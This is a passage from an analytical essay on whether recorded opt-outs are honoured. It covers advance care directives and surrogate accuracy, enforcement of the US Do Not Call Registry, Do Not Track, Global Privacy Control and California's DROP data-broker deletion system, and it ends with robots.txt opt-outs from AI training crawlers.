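A high rate of agreement between patients' recorded wishes and their care may be only weak evidence that doctors follow those wishes. Suppose 100 patients refuse a ventilator and only ten need one. If doctors ventilate all ten, 90% of the patients will have received care that matches their wishes. A useful study would count only the ten who faced the decision, but few studies are large enough to include many such patients.

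Studies that begin with deaths also miss people who survived because someone overrode their refusal. Some may be grateful and others angry, and both reactions matter in judging whether the override was right. A patient with no recorded wish can't have a concordance score. Researchers who drop these patients can compare only people who planned. Those who count them as failures, as the Melbourne trial did, are partly measuring whether anyone wrote the wish down.

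### Has advance care planning failed?

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), the palliative care physicians Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argue that decades of studies have not shown that planning improves care at the end of life or makes it match patients' goals. They say planning depends on a chain of conditions much like the one Fagerlin and Schneider described for living wills. They add that the relative must apply the patient's wishes instead of their own, and that the hospital must be able to provide the care. They think real decisions are too uncertain and emotional for this to work reliably. They would put the effort into helping patients, relatives and doctors make good decisions at the time, but they still want people to name someone they trust to decide for them.

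One reply is that concordance, or whether care matches the patient's wishes, is the wrong test. *Deconstructing the Complexities of Advance Care Planning Outcomes* (McMahan, Tellez and Sudore, 2021) reviewed 69 randomised trials. When trials measured whether patients agreed with their relatives or clinicians about the patient's wishes, 88% of the results were positive. Satisfaction with communication also improved, and relatives and clinicians were less distressed. Results for concordant care were less positive, so the review also partly supports the critics. Randall Curtis, an intensive care physician who had motor neurone disease (ALS), defended planning in *Three Stories About the Value of Advance Care Planning* (2021) by describing benefits to patients and families that trials can easily miss.

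Defenders can also argue that most trials dilute the effect by including many patients whom a directive could not help. A directive can change treatment only if the patient loses the ability to decide, faces a real choice and has nobody present who already knows what they would want. Turnbull and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten unplanned readmissions involved a patient who was both alone and unable to communicate. If a directive improved care by 40 points for such patients and did nothing for the others, the average gain would be less than four points, which is almost certainly too small to detect in a trial of a few hundred people.

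The critics are more convincing about documents that tell doctors what to do, since even in the favourable studies, it is hard to separate the document's effect from that of the patient's circumstances. Their case against conversations is weaker, because the Melbourne trial found large benefits for relatives. Both sides want patients to choose a decision-maker. They disagree mainly about how much effort to spend on recording treatment choices years ahead.

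### When an override serves the person better

Some patients want others to be able to depart from their instructions. Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly doctors and relatives should follow their directives if they developed dementia. Of these patients, 39% would allow no leeway, 31% would allow complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. For the 31%, an override that serves their interests respects their wishes. Few forms record this preference, though one extra question would be enough.

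For everyone else, it depends on whether the record or the relative is more likely to be right. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which relatives guessed what a patient would choose in imagined scenarios. The relatives were right 68% of the time. Directives don't seem to improve these guesses much. In a trial with 401 pairs of older patients and their chosen decision-makers, Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001) found that neither completing a directive nor discussing it made the predictions more accurate.

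Suppose that a choice is yes or no, that the record matches the person's current wish with probability *r*, and that the relative's judgement matches it with probability *f*, independently. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the record is

*r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + f(1 − r)]*

If a relative judges the person's wishes correctly 68% of the time and a recent record is right 80% of the time, the record will be right in about 65% of their disagreements. If the record is old and right only 60% of the time, the relative will be right in about 59% of their disagreements. Staff should therefore follow the record when it is more reliable than the relative, and a relative's unexplained objection should rarely override a recent, specific record.

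Relatives have a stronger case for overriding the record when they know something it doesn't contain. About 89% of the yes decisions on the English donor register came from driving licence applications, and many are years old. If a daughter heard her father change his mind last month, her account is better evidence than a box he ticked years ago. A relative who objects only because they can't bear the thought of surgery deserves kindness from staff, but that objection isn't evidence of what the donor wanted.

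Doctors have a similar reason to depart from a directive when the illness isn't the one the patient had in mind, such as a reversible injury to someone who refused a ventilator because of advancing dementia. They can also start treatment while they look for the document or a relative, because they can withdraw treatment if the patient would have refused it, but they can't undo a death. That reason no longer applies once the doctor knows that a clear refusal covers the current illness, and continuing treatment then overrules the patient.

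## Making callers obey the Do Not Call Registry

Telemarketers who ignore the do-not-call list only want a sale, whereas relatives and doctors who go against a recorded wish usually believe they are serving the patient. The list therefore depends on the threat of punishment, which works on identifiable companies with something to lose but does little against callers who hide their identity.

### How the list is supposed to stop a call

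A sales call to a listed number should stop in four steps:

1. Someone registers the number online, or by calling from that phone.
2. A company that sells by phone, or the call centre it hires, subscribes to the list for the area codes it wants to call, and renews every year.
3. The company deletes the listed numbers from its own call list and checks again at least every 31 days. A newly listed number can therefore receive lawful sales calls for up to a month.
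4. If calls continue, the person can report them to the FTC, which shares the reports with other law enforcement agencies.

Every telemarketer that calls American consumers must download the list, according to TCPAWorld's *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees* (2026). The first five area codes are free. Since October 1, 2026, each additional one has cost $85 a year, and the whole country $23,425, according to Rijo's *Telemarketers face $85 per area code* (2026).

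The FTC reports that only 1,834 organisations paid for access to the registry in fiscal 2025. Another 7,182 had free access because they took five area codes or fewer, as did 709 exempt organisations. The fall in access since 2021 came almost entirely from small users. Their number fell by 25%, while the number of paying organisations fell by only 8%. We can't calculate what share of telemarketers retrieve the list, because nobody knows how many businesses make sales calls.

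Survey companies, charities and political campaigns may call listed numbers because they aren't selling anything. The exception for a company's own customers lasts 18 months. It also covers people who have made an inquiry, but only for three months. Anyone can end these calls by telling the company to stop, even if they remain a customer. Since 2015 the seller has had to prove that the relationship exists. Calls from a sister company are harder to judge, and the FTC asks whether the customer would be surprised to get one.

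Companies have stretched these exceptions. According to the FTC, some claimed that filling in a sweepstakes form made a person their customer. Others bought names from lead generators, firms that collect details of possible buyers, without checking them against the registry. "Consent farms" attract people to websites with offers of prizes or jobs, then treat a click as permission for dozens or even hundreds of other companies to call. The person who clicked has probably forgotten the form by the time a company calls. The FTC's rules allow none of these practices.

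### What a violation can cost

The FTC can ask a court for civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum listed in the online federal regulations (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*). This maximum applies to violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which created the registry, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). It normally rises with inflation each year, but the 2025 amount still applies because a government shutdown stopped officials from producing the price data needed for the adjustment (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

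The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, can also impose fines, and states have some powers of their own. Individuals can sue too, if the same company calls them unlawfully more than once within 12 months. They can ask a court to order the company to stop, and claim up to $500 a call, or $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

These penalties should worry an established business. If a call earns $1 of profit on average, even a one in 50,000 chance of paying the maximum penalty would wipe out that profit. A million illegal calls could in theory bring $53 billion in penalties, but a caller with few assets can lose only what it has, and only if someone finds it.

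Most of the companies that settled with the FTC were easy to find. Columbia House, a mail-order music club, had kept calling former customers after the 18-month exemption ran out. Craftmatic, which sold adjustable beds, had called people who had filled out sweepstakes forms. Ameriquest, a mortgage lender, had called people whose names came from lead generators.

### Did sales calls fall after 2003?

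Early surveys suggest that sales calls fell a great deal for people who signed up. In the Harris Poll mentioned earlier, about nine in ten registrants had noticed fewer calls. In their 2009 annual report, the White House's economic advisers cited a survey from the list's first year in which registrants said their sales calls had dropped from about 30 a month to six.

Both surveys relied on the memory of people who had signed up because they wanted fewer calls. Neither included a comparable group of unregistered households, so part of the drop could have other causes. Still, a four-fifths drop is hard to explain by wishful thinking alone.

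Goh, Hui and Png found that telemarketers probably switched their calls to unregistered households. This indirectly supports the surveys, since telemarketers had a reason to switch only if they were dropping the listed numbers. Together, the studies make it likely that ordinary telemarketers obeyed the list, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

Britain's similar list, the Telephone Preference Service, dates from 1999. Its rules are stricter in some ways, since charities and political parties must respect it and a past purchase doesn't entitle a company to call. In 2014 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, published research suggesting that registration cut live sales calls by about a third. The American survey found a much larger drop, but the British research came ten years later, when internet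 calling was already cheap, so the difference doesn't show that the American list worked better.

Some British firms went into liquidation to escape their fines, and since 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office has been able to fine directors personally.

### What complaints can and can't measure

The FTC counts complaints by fiscal year, which ends on September 30. Its newest Data Book came out on December 11, 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). The 2026 edition had not appeared by early December 2026.

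| Fiscal year | Complaints | About robocalls | Robocall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,008,987 | 3,427,949 | 68% |
| 2022 | 3,054,237 | 1,844,210 | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,118,808 | 1,157,748 | 55% |
| 2024 | 2,085,410 | 1,099,229 | 53% |
| 2025 | 2,618,077 | 1,601,611 | 61% |

Complaints rose by 26% in 2025, and robocalls (calls that play a recorded message) made up 94% of the increase. Most of these robocall complaints are weak evidence of how well the registry works, because a recorded sales call without written permission is illegal whether or not the number is registered. The FTC accepts a complaint about a live caller only after checking that the number called is registered, and it received 802,144 such complaints in 2025, down from 1,100,066 in 2021.

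The FTC has sometimes treated complaints as a count of calls. Its announcement of the 2025 figures said unwanted calls were about 48% below their 2021 level, but it was complaints that had fallen by that much. A year earlier, an official had said in an FTC release that the agency's strategy was "showing clear signs of success", and complaints then rose by a quarter. The Data Book warns that its figures come from unverified reports, not a survey.

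The number of complaints depends on how many unwanted calls people get, how many of those they recognise as illegal, and how many they report, so a fall in any of the three lowers the total. Most people report almost none of these calls. Americans received about 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown*), roughly 11,000 for every complaint the FTC received that year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same messages, but matching them better would hardly close such a large gap.

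Estimates from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, suggest that the number of robocalls barely changed while complaints nearly halved. YouMail put the total at about 50 billion for the whole of 2021, or roughly 4.2 billion a month, and at just over 4.25 billion for June 2026 (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026). YouMail has a commercial interest in the subject. Its total also includes lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen while lawful ones grew.

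Complaint counts also vary by agency and by state. Do-not-call complaints to the FCC rose by 26% between 2023 and 2024, while those to the FTC fell by 2%. Delaware had the most complaints per person of any state in fiscal 2024 and ranked twentieth a year later. In a state of about a million people, a single calling campaign, or a few people who report every call, may be enough to change the total.

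### Callers who never look at the list

The FTC received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in late 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017. Complaint figures are an imperfect measure, but a sixfold rise probably reflects a real increase in robocalls, and changes in technology explain it well.

Internet calling replaced phone lines and paid staff with a computer that can dial huge numbers of people and play them a recording. Suppose a call made by a person costs $1, an automated one costs a tenth of a cent, and each sale brings in $100. The call centre needs one sale in 100 calls to break even. The robocaller needs only one in 100,000, so it has little reason to remove people who dislike sales calls from its list.

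Some callers fake the displayed number, a practice known as spoofing. They may choose a number with the recipient's area code so that the call looks local, or copy the number of a bank or government agency. A household that reports the displayed number may be accusing someone who never called. Spoofing also has lawful uses, such as hiding the location of a domestic violence shelter.

A large share of illegal robocalls, possibly most, comes from overseas, although about 90% of all robocalls seem to start inside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. American agencies can rarely reach callers abroad. Someone already committing fraud in a bank's name also has no reason to worry about a do-not-call violation.

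### Turning to the phone companies

Since regulators often can't find the caller, they have put more duties on the companies that carry the calls. A phone company usually has an address, a licence it could lose and a record of where each call came from.

Caller authentication is meant to expose false numbers. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, works like this:

1. The company where the call starts attaches a digital signature, which states how much it knows about the caller.
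2. A full signature means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. A partial one means that it knows only the customer. The lowest level means that it has verified neither, as with many calls from abroad.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature, then decides whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

Large phone companies have had to use the system since June 2021, but only about 45% of calls carry a full signature. Calls lose their signatures when they pass through older parts of the network, which can't transmit them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system has been credited with an 11% fall in spoofed and illegal robocalls between 2021 and 2022, but adds that its effect on the total is hard to determine.

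A signature is also reliable only if the company that gives it is. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the phone company, Lingo Telecom, had given these calls the highest level of trust, although the displayed number belonged to someone unconnected with them. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million.

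An industry group finds where a call began by asking the company that delivered it who passed it on, then asking that company the same question, until it reaches the source or a company doesn't answer. Phone companies must reply within 24 hours. The FCC can remove companies that don't cooperate from its Robocall Mitigation Database, a register of phone companies and their plans for stopping illegal calls. Other companies must then refuse to carry their calls, which in practice shuts them out of the American network.

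According to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, most recently eight on November 13, 2026. Removal is a more serious threat than an unpaid fine, but the count overstates how many sources of illegal calls the FCC has closed. Investigators had found the first 185 companies in at least one trace, while most of the others were removed for failing to keep their paperwork accurate. The FCC made most of the removals in August 2025, and YouMail still counted more than four billion robocalls in June 2026.

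The FCC has also restricted who can get phone numbers. In December 2025 it tightened the rules for internet calling companies with direct access to numbers, because it said robocallers had used that access to get round authentication and tracing (FCC, 2025). On November 19, 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The FTC has also sued internet calling companies, but a federal judge dismissed one case in March 2024, ruling that the company was covered by a law that protects internet services from liability for their users' content.

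Blocking deals with the calls that still get through. Since December 2025, every phone company in a call's path has had to block calls that claim to come from numbers that never make any, such as unassigned numbers or a bank's incoming helpline. Companies may also use software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as one number making thousands of calls in an hour. The FTC has published the numbers reported in complaints daily since 2017, and several blocking companies say that this helps them identify bad callers.

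Blocking doesn't depend on the caller's cooperation, and it helps people who never registered. In the formula for a registry's effect, it raises the baseline for everyone, which reduces the difference the list can make. But blocking software estimates whether a call is suspicious, not whether the person wants it. A polite sales call from a genuine number will usually get through, and the seller can learn only from the list that the person doesn't want it.

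Text messages have weaker protection than voice calls. The authentication system doesn't cover them, and phone companies have no equivalent of the mitigation database. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Some of that growth may have come from callers who switched to texting as voice calls became harder to complete.

### Fines that nobody pays

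In 2024, the latest year covered by FCC figures, the agency imposed one fine for illegal calls, $6 million on Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden messages. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any penalties that year under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main law on unwanted calls. In 2023, they collected none of that year's penalties either.

The Congressional Research Service appears to contradict this, since it reports that the Justice Department recovered a $9.9 million penalty from an Idaho resident in 2024. Perhaps a court ordered the payment that year but the money had not arrived. In another 2024 case, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty for its part in billions of illegal robocalls, but didn't have to pay because it couldn't afford to.

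The FCC can't collect its own fines. If a caller doesn't pay, the FCC has to ask the Justice Department to go to court, and the department may be unable to find the caller or may have more urgent cases. Between January 2018 and November 2023 the FCC referred nine cases, and the department pursued two. An earlier investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Harton (2019), found that the FCC had imposed $208 million in fines over about four years and collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000.

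The FTC has done much better, collecting nearly $400 million since 2003 from lawsuits against 570 companies and 449 individuals. That is about $18 million a year, roughly what law-abiding organisations paid in fees for the list in 2025. The FTC's report gives no total for the penalties that courts imposed, so we can't calculate a collection rate from it. The nearest available figure, 8%, is old. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, an In Compliance article that draws on the same investigation, puts penalties since 2004 at $1.5 billion and the amount collected at $121 million.

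A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 may make the FCC's fines even harder to collect. AT&T had challenged a $57 million fine over customers' location data, arguing that the FCC had denied it a jury trial. The court disagreed, but only because nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department has proved the case again before a jury. Until then the fine gathers no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the company in other matters. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. Large phone companies may still pay to protect their reputations, a reason robocallers don't have.

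### Private lawsuits and the fight over texts

Private lawsuits don't depend on an agency's priorities, and lawyers have an incentive to bring them because one case can cover thousands of recipients. At $1,500 each, 100,000 unwanted messages could cost a company $150 million. Many recent cases concern texts, but the law lets people sue only over a "telephone call", so courts have to decide whether a text counts as one.

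The FCC has treated texts to mobile phones as calls since 2003, and courts largely followed it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the law. Trial judges soon disagreed about whether texts are calls under this part of the law. Over about a year, at least ten decisions held that they are not, and at least twice as many held that they are, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented texts to DNC numbers* (2026).

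In one case, people who had opted out or joined the list accused Blackstone Medical Services of sending them marketing texts afterward. The trial judge dismissed the case, noting that the clause allowing private lawsuits never mentions text messages (JD Supra, *It's A Brave New World for TCPA Claims*). The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin agreed on July 14, 2026. The law firm Skadden (2026) says it was the first appeals court to decide the point since the Supreme Court's ruling, and expects the decision to reduce the number of such cases.

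The law can also reasonably be read to cover text messages. Congress passed it in 1991, a year before anyone sent a text, so the lack of any mention of them is little evidence that Congress meant to exclude them. A person who joined the list to avoid interruptions would hardly care whether a sales pitch arrives by voice or text. The judges' answer is that Congress can change the wording if it wants a different result. Most trial courts had ruled the other way, so another appeals court could easily disagree.

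For now the ruling removes one kind of lawsuit in three states. *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls"* (Eichhorn and Desilme, 2026) points out that companies there still need consent for some automated texts and that state laws may also apply. The ruling mainly benefits companies that customers can identify and sue, such as Blackstone, since scammers using false numbers were never likely to be sued.

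## Privacy opt-outs with and without a law behind them

Threats of punishment did little against phone callers who could hide. Most websites and advertising companies are easy to identify, so three American privacy opt-outs give a better idea of what a legal duty adds. No law required websites to obey Do Not Track, a signal that browsers sent on a user's behalf. California and several other states require businesses to honour a similar signal, Global Privacy Control. California also runs DROP, which sends one person's deletion request to every registered data broker. Data brokers are businesses that sell personal information they didn't get directly from the person.

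### Do Not Track

When a browser requests a web page, it also sends technical information called headers. Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was an extra header with the value 1 for people who didn't want companies to follow them from site to site. A user ticked a box once, and the browser then sent the header to every site they visited and to the advertising companies with content on the page, so nobody had to search a list.

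Every major browser adopted the Do Not Track signal, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking. In a 2018 survey by the research firm Forrester, about a quarter of American adults said they used it. Very few sites honoured it. Pinterest and Medium were the best-known sites that did, while Google and Facebook never did, and Yahoo and Twitter promised to but later stopped. Tens of millions of people had turned the setting on, and those who thought it protected them may have been worse off than if it hadn't existed.

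Advertisers also tended to read the signal as a request not to show targeted ads, whereas privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting the data. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

The dispute worsened in 2012, when Microsoft decided that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, was drafting a standard that required the signal to reflect the user's own choice. Advertising groups said their members need not honour Microsoft's version, and Yahoo announced that it would ignore it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft, wrote a change to Apache, a widely used web server program, that discarded the signal if it came from Internet Explorer 10. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The consortium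 stopped work on the standard in 2018 because too few companies supported it, and Safari and Firefox have since removed the setting.

### A similar signal with legal force

Global Privacy Control also works through a header. Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed it with browser makers, privacy groups and publishers, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). Unlike Do Not Track, it has a legally defined meaning. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business that receives the signal must stop selling the person's data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different sites.

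The act doesn't cover every site. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) lists three ways a business can fall under it: earning at least $25 million a year, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 Californians a year, or making at least half its revenue from selling such data. A covered site may still send data to a "service provider", a contractor that has agreed not to use the data for its own purposes. In November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to respect the signal, and *SoK* adds Montana, Oregon and Texas to the states that recognise opt-outs of this kind.

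### What the audits found

Anyone can test the signal by switching it on and watching how a site behaves. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues built a program that ran this test on 11,708 sites. The program reads four "privacy strings", short codes in which a site records whether a visitor has opted out. A correct string shows that the site recorded the opt-out, but not that the advertisers on the page followed it.

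*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) used the same program on about 2,070 American bank websites, with manual visits to the 234 it couldn't open. Only 64 sites, or 3%, respected the signal. About 70% allowed third-party cookies, small files that let other companies recognise a visitor, and 60% used marketing cookies. The other 97% weren't necessarily breaking the law, because many banks may be too small for California's act, which also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers. A bank that doesn't sell or share data has no duty to respond to the signal.

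In March 2026 webXray, a company headed by a former Google privacy engineer, visited more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian home internet address, testing each with and without the opt-out signal. Despite the signal, 55% set advertising cookies, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. Google did worst, failing to honour the opt-out 87% of the time, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026).

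As Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations to sue over, so it benefits from alarming results. An advertising cookie also isn't proof of an illegal sale, since the company that set it may be a service provider. But the audit may also overstate compliance, because some of the other 45% of sites may never have used advertising cookies. The share that changed its behaviour because of the signal could be well below 45%.

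Opt-outs made on a website can also fail to reach advertisers. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out in the system the advertising industry built to pass along Californians' choices. This retrieval failure resembles a telemarketer choosing not to download the do-not-call list. In another study, researchers went through the full opt-out process on 330 websites, and nearly 30% of their requests failed.

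### Fines for ignoring the signal

California first penalised a company for ignoring Global Privacy Control in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The settlement doesn't bind other courts, but it showed businesses that the state would treat the signal as a legal request.

The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, announced several more penalties in November 2026. FedEx has to pay $2.975 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). The regulator also alleged that FedEx had falsely denied selling or sharing personal information. A week later, CalPrivacy published *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), which also covers a case against the clothing company Filson. Filson was fined only $217,987 because it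 showed that it couldn't afford millions, but it must stop selling data from people's devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies.

These fines are far smaller than the $5.8 billion that webXray estimated the sites in its audit could owe, but the orders that come with them may matter more. FedEx and Hertz must list the trackers on their sites and test their opt-outs every quarter, and Hertz must publish how many opt-out requests it received as signals. Regulators in three states, including California, have begun a joint sweep for businesses that ignore Global Privacy Control. Past sweeps produced between dozens and hundreds of warning letters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*.

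On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and make businesses honour a signal before they load the tracking tools used to sell or share data. A site that checks for the signal only after it starts tracking may already have passed on the visitor's data.

### One request to every data broker

DROP, short for Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, is closer to the do-not-call list than to a browser signal, because the state holds the requests and data brokers must collect them. Before it opened on January 1, 2026, Californians had to find and apply to each broker separately. According to TechInformed, a 2026 paper that tested the request procedures of 250 brokers found that 43% made it impossible to exercise all the required rights.

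CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the matching process:

1. A separate state system checks that the person lives in California.
2. The person enters details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. They can add a phone's advertising ID, a connected TV's ID or a vehicle identification number.
3. DROP turns the details into scrambled codes by a method called hashing. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody can simply run the method backwards to recover the input.
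4. Each broker downloads the codes, puts its own records into the same standard format and hashes them in the same way.
5. If the codes match, the broker deletes the person's information, apart from data the law lets it keep, such as public records. If the details match several people, it keeps the data but can't sell or share it.
6. The broker reports the result and repeats the process every 45 days, so that it also deletes anything it has collected again.

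The standard format is essential because a stray space or a differently written phone number would produce a different code. Matching also depends on which identifiers a person supplies. By July 15, DROP had more than 345,000 requests with about 1.3 million identifiers, but only a third of the requests included a device or vehicle ID (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*). A broker that knows people only by their phone's advertising ID would find no match for most requests.

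### Sign-ups and first results

| Date in 2026 | DROP requests |
|---|---|
| After eight weeks | 242,000 |
| July 15 | more than 345,000 |
| August 7 | 450,000 |
| Early October | more than 550,000 |

Sign-ups sped up around August 1, when brokers had to start processing requests, but 550,000 people are still only about 1.6% of the roughly 35 million Californians who use the internet. The do-not-call list grew far faster at first, but signing up for DROP takes longer because of the residency check, and people are less likely to notice a broker selling their address than a telemarketer calling. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* reports that a CalPrivacy board member suggested promoting DROP when people re-register their vehicles, much as motor vehicle offices recruit most organ donors.

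About 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week, according to IAPP's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. Two months after processing began, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported that at least one broker had deleted information for 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. More than 650 brokers were registered by then, though many would have had no data on a given person.

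The second figure is impressive if true, but both figures depend on brokers' own reports. A user who sees "record not found" can't tell whether the broker had no data, failed to match the codes or didn't look properly. CalPrivacy has already caught brokers giving incorrect information when they register (*Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information*, 2026). The regulator has begun writing rules for compliance audits, and The Markup has asked readers to help journalists test the system (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

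A data broker that fails to process DROP requests owes $200 per request per day. Barnes & Thornburg calculates in *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) that ignoring 5,000 matching requests for 45 days could cost $45 million. By mid-November CalPrivacy had brought 17 cases against data brokers as part of a campaign against companies that hadn't registered, but it had announced no fine for failing to process DROP requests. LocateSmarter, for example, must pay $116,490 for registering late and for demanding part of people's Social Security numbers before they could opt out.

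It is early for such fines, since the first 45-day cycle ended only in mid-September. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* describes both an industry letter asking for limited enforcement in the first year and a new law that will shorten the cycle to 30 days.

### How much of the difference is the law?

Almost every site ignored Do Not Track. Some businesses now act on Global Privacy Control, data brokers report deleting data for hundreds of thousands of people, and California has fined companies that didn't comply. Legal force could explain the difference, but the three systems also differ in other ways.

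Most of Do Not Track's history came before 2018. By the time Global Privacy Control arrived, many sites had bought software to manage visitors' consent under European privacy law, which made it cheaper to respond to a signal. Global Privacy Control also stops only the sale and sharing of data. Sites can still keep their own records on visitors, so they can accept it more easily than an end to tracking. DROP applies to far fewer companies, about 650, all of which have already registered with the regulator, and the brokers most likely to ignore a request may not be among them.

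A fairer test would compare how the same sites treat visitors from states with and without a law. Studies cited in *PrivAudit* offer some evidence of this kind. They found that many websites "geofence" their opt-out links, showing them only to visitors from certain places. If a company offers Californians a choice and hides it from other visitors on the same day, neither the date nor the technology can explain the difference. But this evidence covers only whether sites offer an opt-out, which they may still fail to honour.

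The law also defines what a recipient must do, which nobody managed for Do Not Track, and punishes recipients who don't do it. These two functions are hard to separate, but a definition alone would probably have achieved little, because companies made money from the data and lost nothing by ignoring the signal. The webXray results suggest that even with both, non-compliance remains widespread unless enforcement is frequent.

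### Is a default signal a choice?

When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer, the advertising industry objected that a default signal doesn't express a choice. The objection has some force. If a browser sends the signal for everyone, websites can't distinguish people who object to tracking from people who don't care, and those that honor the signal lose advertising income from both groups.

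The best reply is that tracking is also a default. People who never open their browser settings haven't agreed to let hundreds of companies follow them. As with organ donation, either default will misrepresent some of the people who never state a preference.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 users object to tracking, and that a quarter of people change a setting they dislike. If the signal is off by default, 20 objectors switch it on and sites go on tracking the other 60. If it is on by default, five of the 20 people who don't mind tracking switch it off, and sites wrongly treat the other 15 as objectors. Having the signal on by default therefore leads to a quarter as many mistakes. If only 30 users in 100 objected, it would lead to more mistakes than having it off, so the better default depends on how many people object and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

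A default can also reflect a user's choice. Someone who installs a browser because it advertises privacy has a good idea of what it will do, and the browser can reasonably send the opt-out signal without asking again. This argument was much weaker for Internet Explorer, which came with Windows.

California's rules largely accept the default signal. Under CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the browser or other tool must make clear, in its settings or in public disclosures, that the signal opts the person out of the sale and sharing of their data. The text doesn't require the person to have switched the signal on. If the person has used a privacy setting to allow a particular business to sell their data, the business must still honour the signal, though it may tell them about the conflict.

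From January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. A browser can comply while leaving the signal off by default, so people who never look for the setting may still not be opted out.

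## Opting out of AI training and who sends the signal

With Global Privacy Control, a visitor states a preference and the website has to follow it. With an opt-out from AI training, the website's owner states the preference, and the visitor is an AI crawler, a program that collects web pages for an AI developer. European lawmakers expected the people whose work is at stake to send the signal, but the companies that host their websites often send it for them, and most websites send none.

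### How a website asks a crawler to stay away

A crawler saves a copy of a web page, then follows the page's links and does the same with each page it reaches. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Many also use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. An opt-out affects only later visits, so it doesn't remove pages from datasets developers already hold.

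Owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers should read before they fetch anything else on the site. Websites have used such files since 1994, originally to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. The file doesn't block anyone, so a crawler can ignore it. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
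```

The slash stands for every page on the site, and the asterisk for every crawler that the file doesn't name. This owner asks GPTBot to fetch nothing. Other crawlers may fetch everything, and their operators may use the pages in search results but not for AI training. The last line is a Content Signal, a format that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. It covers how operators may use a page after their crawlers fetch it, whereas "Disallow" covers whether a crawler should fetch the page.

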